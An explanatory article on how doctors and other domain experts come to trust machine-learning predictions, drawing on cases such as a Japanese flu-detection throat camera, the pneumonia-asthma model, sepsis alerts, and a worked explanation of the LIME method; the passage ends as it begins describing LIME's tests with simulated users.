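# Domain experts' trust in machine-learning predictions, and how models and experts can communicate

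## Domain experts, predictions and the two directions of communication

A machine-learning model is a computer program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Doctors, teachers and other professionals now receive these predictions about their patients and students, mostly from models that someone else built. Whether they have good reason to act on a prediction depends on what they can find out about the model. The model may also lack information that only they have.

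A doctor might see a patient who is sneezing and has a headache but no fatigue. If a model gives flu as the probable diagnosis, the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe an antiviral drug, take a swab first, or look for another illness. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses an imaginary patient like this one to argue that models should come with explanations. A real system of this kind reached Japanese clinics in December 2022. It connects a throat camera to a model that combines photographs of the pharynx with the patient's symptoms and history. *Examining the Use of an Artificial Intelligence Model to Diagnose Influenza* (Okiyama, Fukuda and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model was trained on data from 7,831 patients at 64 hospitals.

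The doctor here is the *domain expert*, a person skilled in the field that the output is about, who doesn't need to know any machine learning. A *machine-learning expert* knows how to build, train and test models but may know little medicine. Some people are both, including three of the camera's developers, who are physicians. The output "flu" is a *prediction*, even though it concerns the patient's present state, not the future. The doctor makes the *decision*, which also depends on things like how dangerous flu would be for this patient and what harm an unnecessary drug might do.

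*Reliance* is whether the doctor then follows the prediction or sets it aside. It can differ from how much the doctor would say they trust the model. A doctor over-relies by following wrong predictions and under-relies by rejecting correct ones.

Developers commonly judge a model by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of cases it gets right in data they collected but did not use for training. Okiyama and colleagues also tested the camera on 659 new patients, who came to 11 hospitals later the same winter. PCR, the standard laboratory test, found flu in 196 of them. The model detected 76% of these patients (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 88% of the others (its specificity), for an overall accuracy of about 84%.

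An *explanation* is what a system shows a person to convey why the model gave its output. It can be words, numerical weights, past examples or regions of an image. For the imaginary flu patient, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Okiyama and colleagues made heat maps of throat photographs, which showed that the model often used follicles, small nodules on the back wall of the throat.

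### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues define two kinds of trust. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on that one output, and trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use. A doctor seeing a patient needs to trust the prediction, while whoever decides that the clinic should install the camera needs to trust the model.

A person can trust a model but not a particular prediction, or the reverse. A doctor who thinks well of the camera may still reject "flu" for a patient whose husband tested positive for COVID-19 the day before. The published figures partly support this caution. With the sensitivity, specificity and number of flu cases in the 2022 test, about 27 of every 100 "flu" outputs would have been wrong, and the camera's average performance doesn't show which ones.

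It is also hard to know how far to trust the model because the conditions of use can change after the test. The developers collected their training cases between November 2019 and January 2020, when COVID-19 had barely reached Japan, and no hospital in the later test reported a suspected case among its patients. In *Infectious disease diagnosis by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Mori, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2026) tried the camera at two Japanese medical centers between February 2024 and March 2025. Among 99 patients who had COVID-19 and a negative antigen test for flu, the camera diagnosed flu in 23. PCR confirmed that all 23 had COVID-19 and none had flu. Mori and colleagues suspect that follicles caused the errors, since COVID-19 can also produce them.

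The same study also found that the camera agreed with rapid antigen tests in only 62% of 713 patients without COVID-19. Follicles appear early, but antigen tests miss many flu infections, especially in the first hours after symptoms begin. Some of the disagreements may therefore be the antigen test's mistakes, so comparing the 62% with the PCR-based results of 2022 doesn't show that the model has deteriorated. This problem doesn't affect the 23 errors on COVID-19 patients.

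Trust in a model is *warranted* when it comes from the model's actual reliability and matches that reliability. A doctor who relied on the camera during a COVID-19 wave because of the 2022 results would have had a reasonable basis for trusting it, but would still have trusted it too much.

### The problem as Kim's thesis states it

The physicians at those two centers had learned that the same nodules can mean a different virus, and the model lacked this knowledge. The camera requires inputs such as age, symptoms, vaccination and contact with infected people, but none of them lets a doctor enter such a lesson. Mori and colleagues published a paper and called for closer collaboration between engineers and medical staff.

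*Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration* (Kim, 2015), an MIT doctoral thesis, contrasts product recommendations with emergency planning and medicine. A shopping site can compute its suggestions without involving the customer, because a bad one does little harm. In emergency planning and medicine, Kim argues, a system needs the domain knowledge of human experts, and it must be transparent if they are to trust it and use it in their daily work. Ordinary machine learning meets neither requirement. It is not designed to draw knowledge from the way experts normally work, and it gives them no way to add their knowledge or understand its output.

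This rests on the claim that models are good at computing over fine-grained data, while people are better at abstracting from experience and applying what they learn in one field to another. If so, a joint system could outperform either alone, provided that information can pass between them.

The claim about trust is more a premise of the thesis than a finding. The results Kim summarizes at the start concern how accurately a model recovers a team's plan, how well people understand groups in a data set, and how satisfied users are with groupings they helped to shape. *iBCM*, the companion technical report by Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015), cites earlier studies of adaptive software for the link between transparency and trust.

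One of the thesis's three projects shows how hard it is to draw knowledge from experts' normal work. Kim recruited 96 people to plan, in pairs, responses to imaginary emergencies such as a radioactive leak by text chat. A model then had to infer each pair's final plan. The chats were short and full of suggestions that the pair soon dropped, so Kim combined a statistical model with a program that checks whether a plan is logically feasible. The inferred plans averaged 86% accuracy, a composite of three scores: the share of inferred actions that belonged in the final plan, how well the model discarded rejected ideas, and whether the order was right. The planners did not have to change how they worked, but human analysts had to code each relevant message by hand as an ordered set of actions before the model could use it. Kim left the automation of that step to other research.

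### From model to expert, from expert to model

Kim sorts earlier work by the direction in which information travels and by whether the model changes as a result. The table applies these two criteria to the main families of methods.

| Approach | What the expert gives the model | What the model gives the expert | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Correct answers for cases that the model selects | Little beyond the request | Yes |
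| Semi-supervised grouping | Constraints, based on cases that the person selects | Little | Yes |
| Interpretable models | Nothing | Weights, rules or examples that a person can read | No |
| Visualization of results | Usually nothing | A picture of the current result | Hardly or not at all |
| Expert systems such as TEIRESIAS | Rules | The chain of rules behind a conclusion | Yes |

In active learning, the program picks the cases whose labels would help it most, and a person labels them. For the flu camera, the program might send a specialist a hundred throat photographs that are hard to classify. The specialist's knowledge enters the model only as one label per photograph, so the specialist can't add that these nodules also occur in COVID-19. "Semi-supervised" usually refers to learning from a few labeled and many unlabeled cases. Kim means the versions in which people browse the data,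 choose the cases themselves and tell the program, for instance, that two items belong together. Neither approach is designed to make the result understandable to the person who helped.

Interpretable models carry information in the opposite direction, from the model to the expert. Kim identifies at least three widely known types: linear models that use only a few inputs, decision trees and lists of rules, and models that classify a new case by its resemblance to stored examples. A domain expert reading such a model may notice an error, but can correct it only through a machine-learning expert.

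Methods that let people steer a model more freely already existed when Kim wrote, but Kim criticizes several of them for the language they required people to use. One system for grouping documents expected users to adjust keyword weights, and another worked with n-grams (runs of consecutive words). These terms are natural for a machine-learning expert but unfamiliar to most lawyers or nurses. A planner for search-and-rescue teams had a different limitation. It combined records of how lost people behave with the searchers' own estimates of the likely routes, but the searchers gave those estimates only once, at the start, and had no way to see their effect and revise them.

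### TEIRESIAS, a two-way exchange without learning from data

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes the clearest early example of communication in both directions, a 1970s program called TEIRESIAS. Expert systems were programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning with a large store of hand-written rules, and the specialist normally needed a programmer to enter each rule. TEIRESIAS took over much of the programmer's work. Davis developed it around MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics for infections.

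Davis draws communication between the program and the expert as two arrows, with "explanation" running from the program to the expert and "knowledge transfer" running back. Explanation comes first because experts cannot repair a program's knowledge until they know what it already contains and how the program used it. Specialists have also never put much of what they know into words. Davis therefore argues that a doctor will find an open question such as "What should I know about the patient?" harder to answer than a question about one specific mistake, asked when the doctor can see the facts of the case and every rule that led to the mistake.

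A session from December 1975 shows the procedure. MYCIN had named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and listed two other bacteria that should have appeared. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which gave weak support to *Pseudomonas* when a bacterium had a certain shape and staining and its family was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said that MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then listed the two rules that might have identified it and marked the conditions that had failed. The expert judged that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, which meant that a rule was missing.

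The expert typed the new rule in nearly plain English: if an infection was a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood) and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there was strong evidence for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS at first misread each line as two conditions, and the expert corrected it with a few commands. The program then did what Davis calls second-guessing. It compared the rule with a statistical profile of similar rules, found that these usually had a condition about where the organism entered the body, and offered to add one. The expert accepted this suggestion and rejected a second. When TEIRESIAS ran the case again, its results no longer included *Pseudomonas* and now included the two missing bacteria.

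This session was a demonstration. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, which he chose because it would exercise many of the program's functions, and the log lists the expert at the keyboard as "Dr. Davis." The session therefore shows that such an exchange was technically possible, but not how often a practicing physician would have succeeded. Davis also states that the method assumes MYCIN's way of reasoning is already sound and that the expert can understand it in outline.

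Kim credits TEIRESIAS with a two-way exchange that required no programming skill, but says a key disadvantage of such systems is that they do not learn from large data sets. Davis had said much the same. TEIRESIAS did form generalizations about its stored rules and used them for second-guessing, but it did not attempt to derive new medical knowledge and depended on strong cooperation from the expert. The neural networks in the throat camera, by contrast, learned from thousands of patients' photographs but contain no single rule about follicles that a doctor could look up and change.

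### The works behind "Kim et al. (2015)"

Kim's thesis set out to join the two halves, and Randall Davis sat on its examining committee. Citations to "Kim et al. (2015)" for this work can refer to either the thesis or *iBCM*, a technical report by Kim, Glassman, Johnson and Shah that MIT's computer science laboratory issued on April 1, 2015. The report presents the interactive Bayesian Case Model, a program that sorts data into groups and lets users correct the grouping through examples. The thesis, which Kim wrote alone, devotes its fourth chapter to the same model.

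An earlier paper, *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2014), is easy to confuse with both. It introduced the version without interaction, which describes each group by a representative example and its most important features but does not let the user change them. The same paper also appears as Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) because a copy posted online is dated March 2015.

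## Why acting on a prediction requires trust

Suppose a model gives a patient a probability p of having an illness that a drug can treat. Treating a sick patient brings a benefit B, compared with leaving the patient untreated. Treating a healthy one does harm H. The doctor doesn't know which kind of patient this is, so the expected gain from treating is

pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. Adding pH to both sides gives p(B + H) > H, so the doctor should treat when

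p > H / (H + B)

The model supplies p. B and H come from medical knowledge and the patient's circumstances, and the model usually has no information about either.

If B = 8 and H = 2, measured in the same unit, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2, so the drug is worth giving even to many patients who are probably healthy. If the model predicts a risk of 0.30, the expected gain from treating is 0.30 × 8 − 0.70 × 2 = +1.0, and the doctor should treat.

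That calculation assumes the 0.30 is correct. If only 10 in 100 patients like this one have the illness, the gain is 0.10 × 8 − 0.90 × 2 = −1.0, and acting on the prediction does harm on average. The doctor doesn't know which rate applies. Suppose the rate must be either 0.30 or 0.10, and let q be the probability the doctor assigns to 0.30. The expected gain is then q × 1.0 − (1 − q) × 1.0 = 2q − 1, which is positive only if q is greater than one half, so the doctor should act only if they judge that the model's figure is more likely than not to be correct. Trusting the prediction means making this judgment. The model can't make it for the doctor, because the doctor would also have to decide whether to trust any figure the model gave for its own reliability.

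The requirement that q exceed one half depends on the numbers. If the true rate might be zero instead of 0.10, acting would lose 2.0 and q would have to exceed two thirds. If the drug were much more valuable, with B = 38, the threshold for treating would fall to 0.05. Both 0.30 and 0.10 are above that, so the doctor should treat either way and doesn't need to decide whether the figure is right. Trust matters when a plausible error would move the patient across the threshold. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) include a similar condition in their definition of trust, which requires a person to understand that something undesirable is possible but not certain. For example, a loan officer trusts a credit score only if they understand that the score could be wrong and the applicant could default.

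### How held-out accuracy can mislead

A model's accuracy on held-out cases is the most obvious evidence for trusting its predictions, but it can be misleading because those cases come from the same source as the training cases. A model that relies on a peculiarity of that source can do well on both sets and may do worse on cases from elsewhere.

Sometimes the data contain a clue that will be missing or worthless once the model is in use, a fault known as leakage. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the answer the model had to predict. This could happen if a specialist clinic issued its own block of numbers. A model that relied on ID numbers would do very well on held-out patients but fail on a new patient whose number came from elsewhere.

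A similar problem affected the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals in many countries use to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% when the model used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had learned to detect signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it worked best for patients whose doctors no longer needed a warning.

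Conditions can also change between training and use, as they did for the flu camera when COVID-19 spread. Sometimes people cause the change by reacting to the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of credit scores. Borrowers can improve their ratio of debt to available credit by asking for a higher limit and spending as before. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay, so the model's earlier accuracy no longer applies to them.

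A spurious correlation is harder to notice because it can mislead even when nothing has changed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% held-out accuracy, partly by using words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting" and "Host".

Finally, the test may measure the wrong goal. A model that recommends articles can gain accuracy by favoring clickbait, even though clickbait may drive readers away in the long run. Lipton notes that an employer wants productive staff but must also hire ethically and legally, and those aims are hard to express as a number for a model to maximize.

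### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known medical case involves more than one of these problems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

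The reason was a rule learned by another, less accurate model that expressed its findings as if-then statements. The rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about the pattern, which they thought was probably real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. People with asthma may also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The care was so effective that these patients died less often than others.

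The rule was correct as a forecast but dangerous as a guide to admission, because the low risk depended on treatment that a hospital might withhold from patients with low risk scores. The hospital needed to know the probability that a patient would die *if sent home*, but the data could only be used to estimate the probability of death under the care that such patients normally received. Testing the rule on held-out patients could not reveal the difference, because those with asthma had also received the better care. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would be right to use the same pattern.

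The researchers knew how to repair the neural network's handling of asthma, for instance by retraining it without asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

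Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. They used a model that adds up separate effects:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a fixed function that converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs, and a doctor can inspect it as a heat map. The model used 46 inputs and ten pairs of them. Being readable did not make it less accurate on these data. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common method whose results people cannot easily read.

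The asthma effect appeared again, along with lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these had the same cause. An expert can delete such an effect from the model or redraw its curve. Caruana warns against deleting the variables from the data instead, though that seems simpler. One likely reason is that other inputs carry some of the same information. These data also record wheezing, for example, so a retrained model might recover part of the asthma pattern from it.

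The case is good evidence that an accurate model can contain a dangerous pattern and that a readable model can reveal it. It is not evidence of how the neural network would have affected patients, because the researchers never put it into use. They also couldn't read what the network had learned about asthma. A simpler model trained on the same data had learned the pattern, and Caruana infers from this that the network had too.

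### Sepsis alerts that clinicians answer or ignore

Rejecting a model also has a downside, since an accurate prediction changes nothing if nobody acts on it. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians have responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) report that a physician or another senior clinician evaluated 89% of its alerts at five hospitals over two years.

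*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so most of these alerts were false alarms. Responding to them can still make sense, because 0.38 is well above the threshold of 0.2 given by the values used above, B = 8 and H = 2. The real threshold is probably lower, because the clinician's first step is to examine the patient, which does little harm if the patient doesn't have sepsis.

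Henry, Adams and colleagues found that when clinicians used the tool, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter. In 2022, Roy Adams and others from the same group published a further study in *Nature Medicine* that compared sepsis patients according to whether a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were, the researchers found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed within that time.

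The comparison can't establish that prompt responses saved these lives, because clinicians chose which alerts to answer and no one assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a sepsis patient whose case was complex or atypical. Such patients may do worse however quickly anyone responds. Factors related to the clinician had the strongest association with whether an alert received attention, and a doctor who answers promptly may also be better at treating sepsis or have a quieter shift. Adjustment removes only the differences that the records capture. Staff may also hurry to the patients who look sickest, which would bias the comparison in the other direction. Scientific American and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* both call the TREWS study a trial, which makes it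 sound more conclusive than it is. Two of the researchers and their university also stand to receive revenue from the company that licenses TREWS.

A randomized trial avoids the problem by switching the alert on for some patients and off for others, then comparing the two groups whether or not staff responded. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, found only three that examined the alerts' effects in practice and not just their accuracy. One studied TREWS, and another was a randomized trial at a single center in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% under usual care. This is better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, although the gain was modest and the trial tested a different system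 from TREWS.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was about 19% lower where an alert system was in use (95% confidence interval, 9% to 29%). This too is an association, and it concerns sepsis alerts in general.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals in 2018 and 2019 to find out why clinicians used TREWS. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. They didn't see their limited understanding as an obstacle, or think that understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. They had built up trust by watching how the system behaved with different kinds of patients, listening to colleagues who recommended it,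 and reading about how its developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the ones in the physician's own department.

The clinicians also saw the final decision as theirs and valued being able to check an alert at the bedside. At their request, the developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which gave the clinicians something to check. This may have reduced the warning time, but Henry, Kornfield and colleagues think it probably made the alerts easier to accept.

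The interviews covered twenty people at one hospital, all of whom already used the system, so the results can't show how clinicians in general come to trust a model. People's accounts of their own reasons may also be incomplete. Still, the interviews are evidence against Kim's premise that experts will trust a system only if it is transparent.

### Lipton's objection: why accuracy might be enough

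If a good record is enough for these clinicians, it is unclear what explanations add. Lipton raised this problem in 2016 in response to papers that presented interpretability, roughly how well people can understand a model, as a prerequisite for trust. He names papers by Kim and by Ribeiro and colleagues as examples. He argues that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose.

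The argument is sound under that definition of trust, but Lipton describes several others. A person may simply feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding is of no use. Trust may also mean confidence that the model will do well at the real task under real conditions. The pneumonia network scored well on its test set, but that did not justify this kind of confidence. Lipton writes that people may also trust a model to forecast crime rates accurately without trusting it to account for racial bias in its training data, or for the effect of sending more police to neighborhoods that already have too many.

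Another sense of trust is being comfortable handing over control. Here it matters which cases the model gets right, as well as how many. Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly. If both fail on the same ten, letting the model decide leads to no extra errors. If the model fails on ten patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly, the two together could in principle get all 100 right, but not if the doctor hands over control.

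Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is no better than chance. Suppose it is right for 90% of loan applicants in one group and 10% in another group of the same size, so it is right for half of them overall. A loan officer who learns this has good reason to trust the model's predictions for the first group, even though the model hasn't improved. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting that a model is correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. In the earlier example, knowing these patterns gives the doctor different values of q for different patients, which overall accuracy can't provide.

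They also insist that anyone who speaks of trust should state what the person trusts the model to do, which they call the contract. The contract could be accuracy or the protection of private data, and evidence that a model is accurate gives little reason to think it protects private data.

A person's trust can also match a model's reliability by luck. Such trust is appropriate but not warranted, a distinction that *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws. For example, a doctor might trust an excellent model because its screens look professional. The level of trust is right, but it would stay the same if an update made the model much worse. Some TREWS clinicians used the system because a department head had endorsed it, so whether their trust was warranted depends on what the department head knew.

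*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines three terms for how well trust fits a system. *Calibration* is the match between trust and what the system can do. *Resolution* is how finely trust varies with the system's capability. *Specificity* is the extent to which trust depends on a particular function of the system, or on its capability at a particular moment. If a doctor had kept trusting the flu camera's 2022 results during a COVID-19 wave, that trust would have lacked specificity.

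Failures of this kind occurred long before machine learning became common in medicine. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the first error misuse and the second disuse. These terms correspond to the over-reliance and under-reliance that researchers now measure in experiments with professionals.

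According to Lee and See, people can base their trust on how a system has performed, how it works, or what its designers intended it for. The TREWS clinicians based their trust mainly on performance and to some extent on purpose, as when one said that using a tool meant applying its creators' judgment. In the pneumonia project, information about how a model worked revealed the danger.

### Whether trust requires interpretability

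Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will, without looking inside it, is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust the device. Shen treats a model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, so trusting it means predicting its behavior on the cases and tasks the user cares about. The user can measure that behavior directly with enough fresh cases of the right kind, and otherwise has to infer it from other evidence.

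"Not necessary" fits the interviews about TREWS as a description of how people come to trust models. The pneumonia case is a harder test, because the question there is whether trust would have been *warranted*. No one could ethically have sent high-risk patients home to see how many died, so the cases needed for a direct measurement were unavailable.

A tester could still have found the asthma pattern by running the neural network. Changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record would presumably have lowered the predicted risk. But the tester would have had to think of asthma, or else try all 46 inputs and perhaps their 1,035 pairs, and then recognize which results were medically absurd. With the rule-based model, people who weren't looking for the pattern could see it. Shen partly agrees, acknowledging that interpretability can require much less data and works better when no one has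 specified exactly what the model should do. So interpretability seems unnecessary in principle, but it can be the easiest way to find a fault that nobody anticipated.

The claim that interpretability is not *sufficient* is easier to defend. In the readable pneumonia model, the curve for heart rate showed almost no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues then found that the data contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the entry was zero, which meant either that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. A cardiologist who read the curve without knowing this could easily have misunderstood it.

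A model's weights can mislead even someone who reads them accurately. Lipton notes that a model may associate vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Reading a model also doesn't show how often it is right, which has to be tested on new cases. Shen adds that using a separate method to produce the explanation can create another trust problem, because the user may not know whether the explanation is reliable.

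Shen's claim that trust requires running the model at will is less convincing for individual experts. The clinicians in the interviews saw what TREWS did with the patients who happened to come in, and they relied on tests that others had run. Someone has to run a model to test it, but that person's report can warrant a doctor's trust.

Such a report describes groups of patients, so the doctor still has to judge whether it applies to the patient in the room. An explanation of the individual prediction could help. A doctor who saw that a history of asthma had lowered a pneumonia patient's score would know to disregard that part of the score. A program can produce such an explanation without access to the inside of the model. It alters the patient's record many times, runs the model on each version, and records which changes alter the prediction.

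## Explaining one prediction: the LIME method

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is one of the most widely used programs of this kind. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its many variants. *Model-agnostic* means that LIME only needs to run the model, so it works the same way for any type of model, such as a neural network or a large set of decision trees. *Local* means that it describes how the model behaves on inputs similar to the one being explained. A complex model rarely has a short description that is accurate for all inputs, but its behavior around a single case may be simple enough to summarize with a few weights.

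### From a nurse's note to a list of weights

A model might read the note a nurse writes when a patient arrives at an emergency department and estimate the probability that the patient has an urgent heart problem. LIME would explain one of the model's predictions in five steps.

1. LIME represents the note in a form that a person can read. The model itself may turn each word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a doctor. LIME uses a list with one entry for each distinct word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original note is a row of ones. For a photograph, each entry stands for a patch of similar neighboring pixels, and 0 means that LIME has grayed out the patch.
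2. It makes many altered copies of the note. For each copy it chooses at random how many words to remove, and then which ones. The standard software makes 5,000 copies and deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
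5. It fits a linear model to these results, one that simply adds up a fixed number for each word present. This model may use at most K words, where K is a limit such as six or ten. Those words and their numbers are the explanation.

A positive number means that the word raises the probability, and a negative number means that it lowers it.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one formula:

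ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case to explain, ξ(x) is its explanation, and f(x) is the probability that the model f gives for x. G is a family of simple models, and g is one of them. L measures how badly g imitates f on inputs near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means the g that minimizes their sum.

For L, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared loss:

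L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The formula represents each altered copy both as z, in the original model's input format, and as z′, a list of ones and zeros. The linear model is g(z′) = w · z′, where w holds one weight for each word, so g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the words still present. For each copy, the formula squares the difference between the original model's output for z and g(z′), then multiplies the square by the copy's weight πₓ(z). The results are then added up over all the copies.

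The weights come from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original and the copy. An identical copy has distance 0 and weight 1. The kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. For text, the software uses a distance of 1 − √(1 − s/d) when it has removed s of the d distinct words, so the distance depends only on the share removed. With the default width that Mardaoui and Garreau report, a copy missing a quarter of the words gets a weight of 0.87, a copy missing half gets 0.50, and a copy missing three quarters gets 0.14.

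The last part, Ω(g), is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which rules out longer explanations. Finding the best K words exactly would take too much computation, so LIME approximates them by first running Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty weakens, words enter the model, and LIME selects K of them this way. It then drops the penalty and fits the weights of those K words by ordinary least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a random forest (a model that averages decision trees, here 1,000 of them) and about ten minutes for a large image network.

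### An example with two words

Suppose the note contains the words "chest" and "pain," and LIME varies only these two. The table lists the four possible versions, with weights chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Words left in the note | Model's output | Weight of this version | Output of the fitted linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chest" and "pain" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.86 |
| only "chest" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
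| only "pain" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.30 |

The published formula has no intercept, but the software adds one, a constant b that applies whichever words are present. The model treats the two words alike, so both get the same weight w, and LIME has to minimize

(0.9 − b − 2w)² + 2 × 0.5 × (0.2 − b − w)² + 0.1 × (0.1 − b)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to b and w to zero gives two equations:

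2.1b + 3w = 1.11
3b + 5w = 2

The solution is w = 0.58 and b = −0.30. The doctor would see "chest +0.58, pain +0.58."

This shows that the prediction depends heavily on these two words, both of which push it upward. If the nurse had written "no chest pain," the doctor could see at once that the model was reacting to "chest pain" and ignoring the "no."

The explanation also hides that the effect of "pain" depends on whether the note contains "chest". Adding "pain" to a note that already contains "chest" raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, but adding it to a note with neither word raises it only from 0.1 to 0.2. The weight of 0.58 for "pain" is a compromise between these increases of 0.7 and 0.1. A doctor who took it as the general effect of "pain" would wrongly expect the model to flag a note about knee pain. The intercept of −0.30 is a sign of this problem, because a probability can't be negative,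 but users normally see only the largest word weights.

For the same model, the compromise also depends on the kernel width. Each word would get 0.40 if all four versions had the same weight, and 0.70 if the version with neither word had almost none.

Mardaoui and Garreau derived general formulas for the weights LIME gives to words when it explains simple text models. One such model outputs 1 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. For a long text and a very wide kernel, the formulas give each of the two words a weight of about 0.5 and every other word a weight near zero. A model that adds 0.5 for each of the two words separately gets the same weights. LIME therefore finds the right words in both cases, but its weights can't show whether the model requires both words together or counts each one separately.

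Mardaoui and Garreau consider their results reassuring overall, and for simple models that seems fair. One of their examples is a model that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food," or if it contains both "about" and "everything." Under the same conditions, LIME gives "food" a weight of roughly 0.7 and the other two words 0.2 each, which is a reasonable summary. If the model is linear, LIME's weights are approximately proportional to what each word contributes to the output. They left nonlinear models, apart from simple trees, to future work.

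### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They used 2,000 reviews of each type, training each model on 1,600 reviews and keeping 400 for testing.

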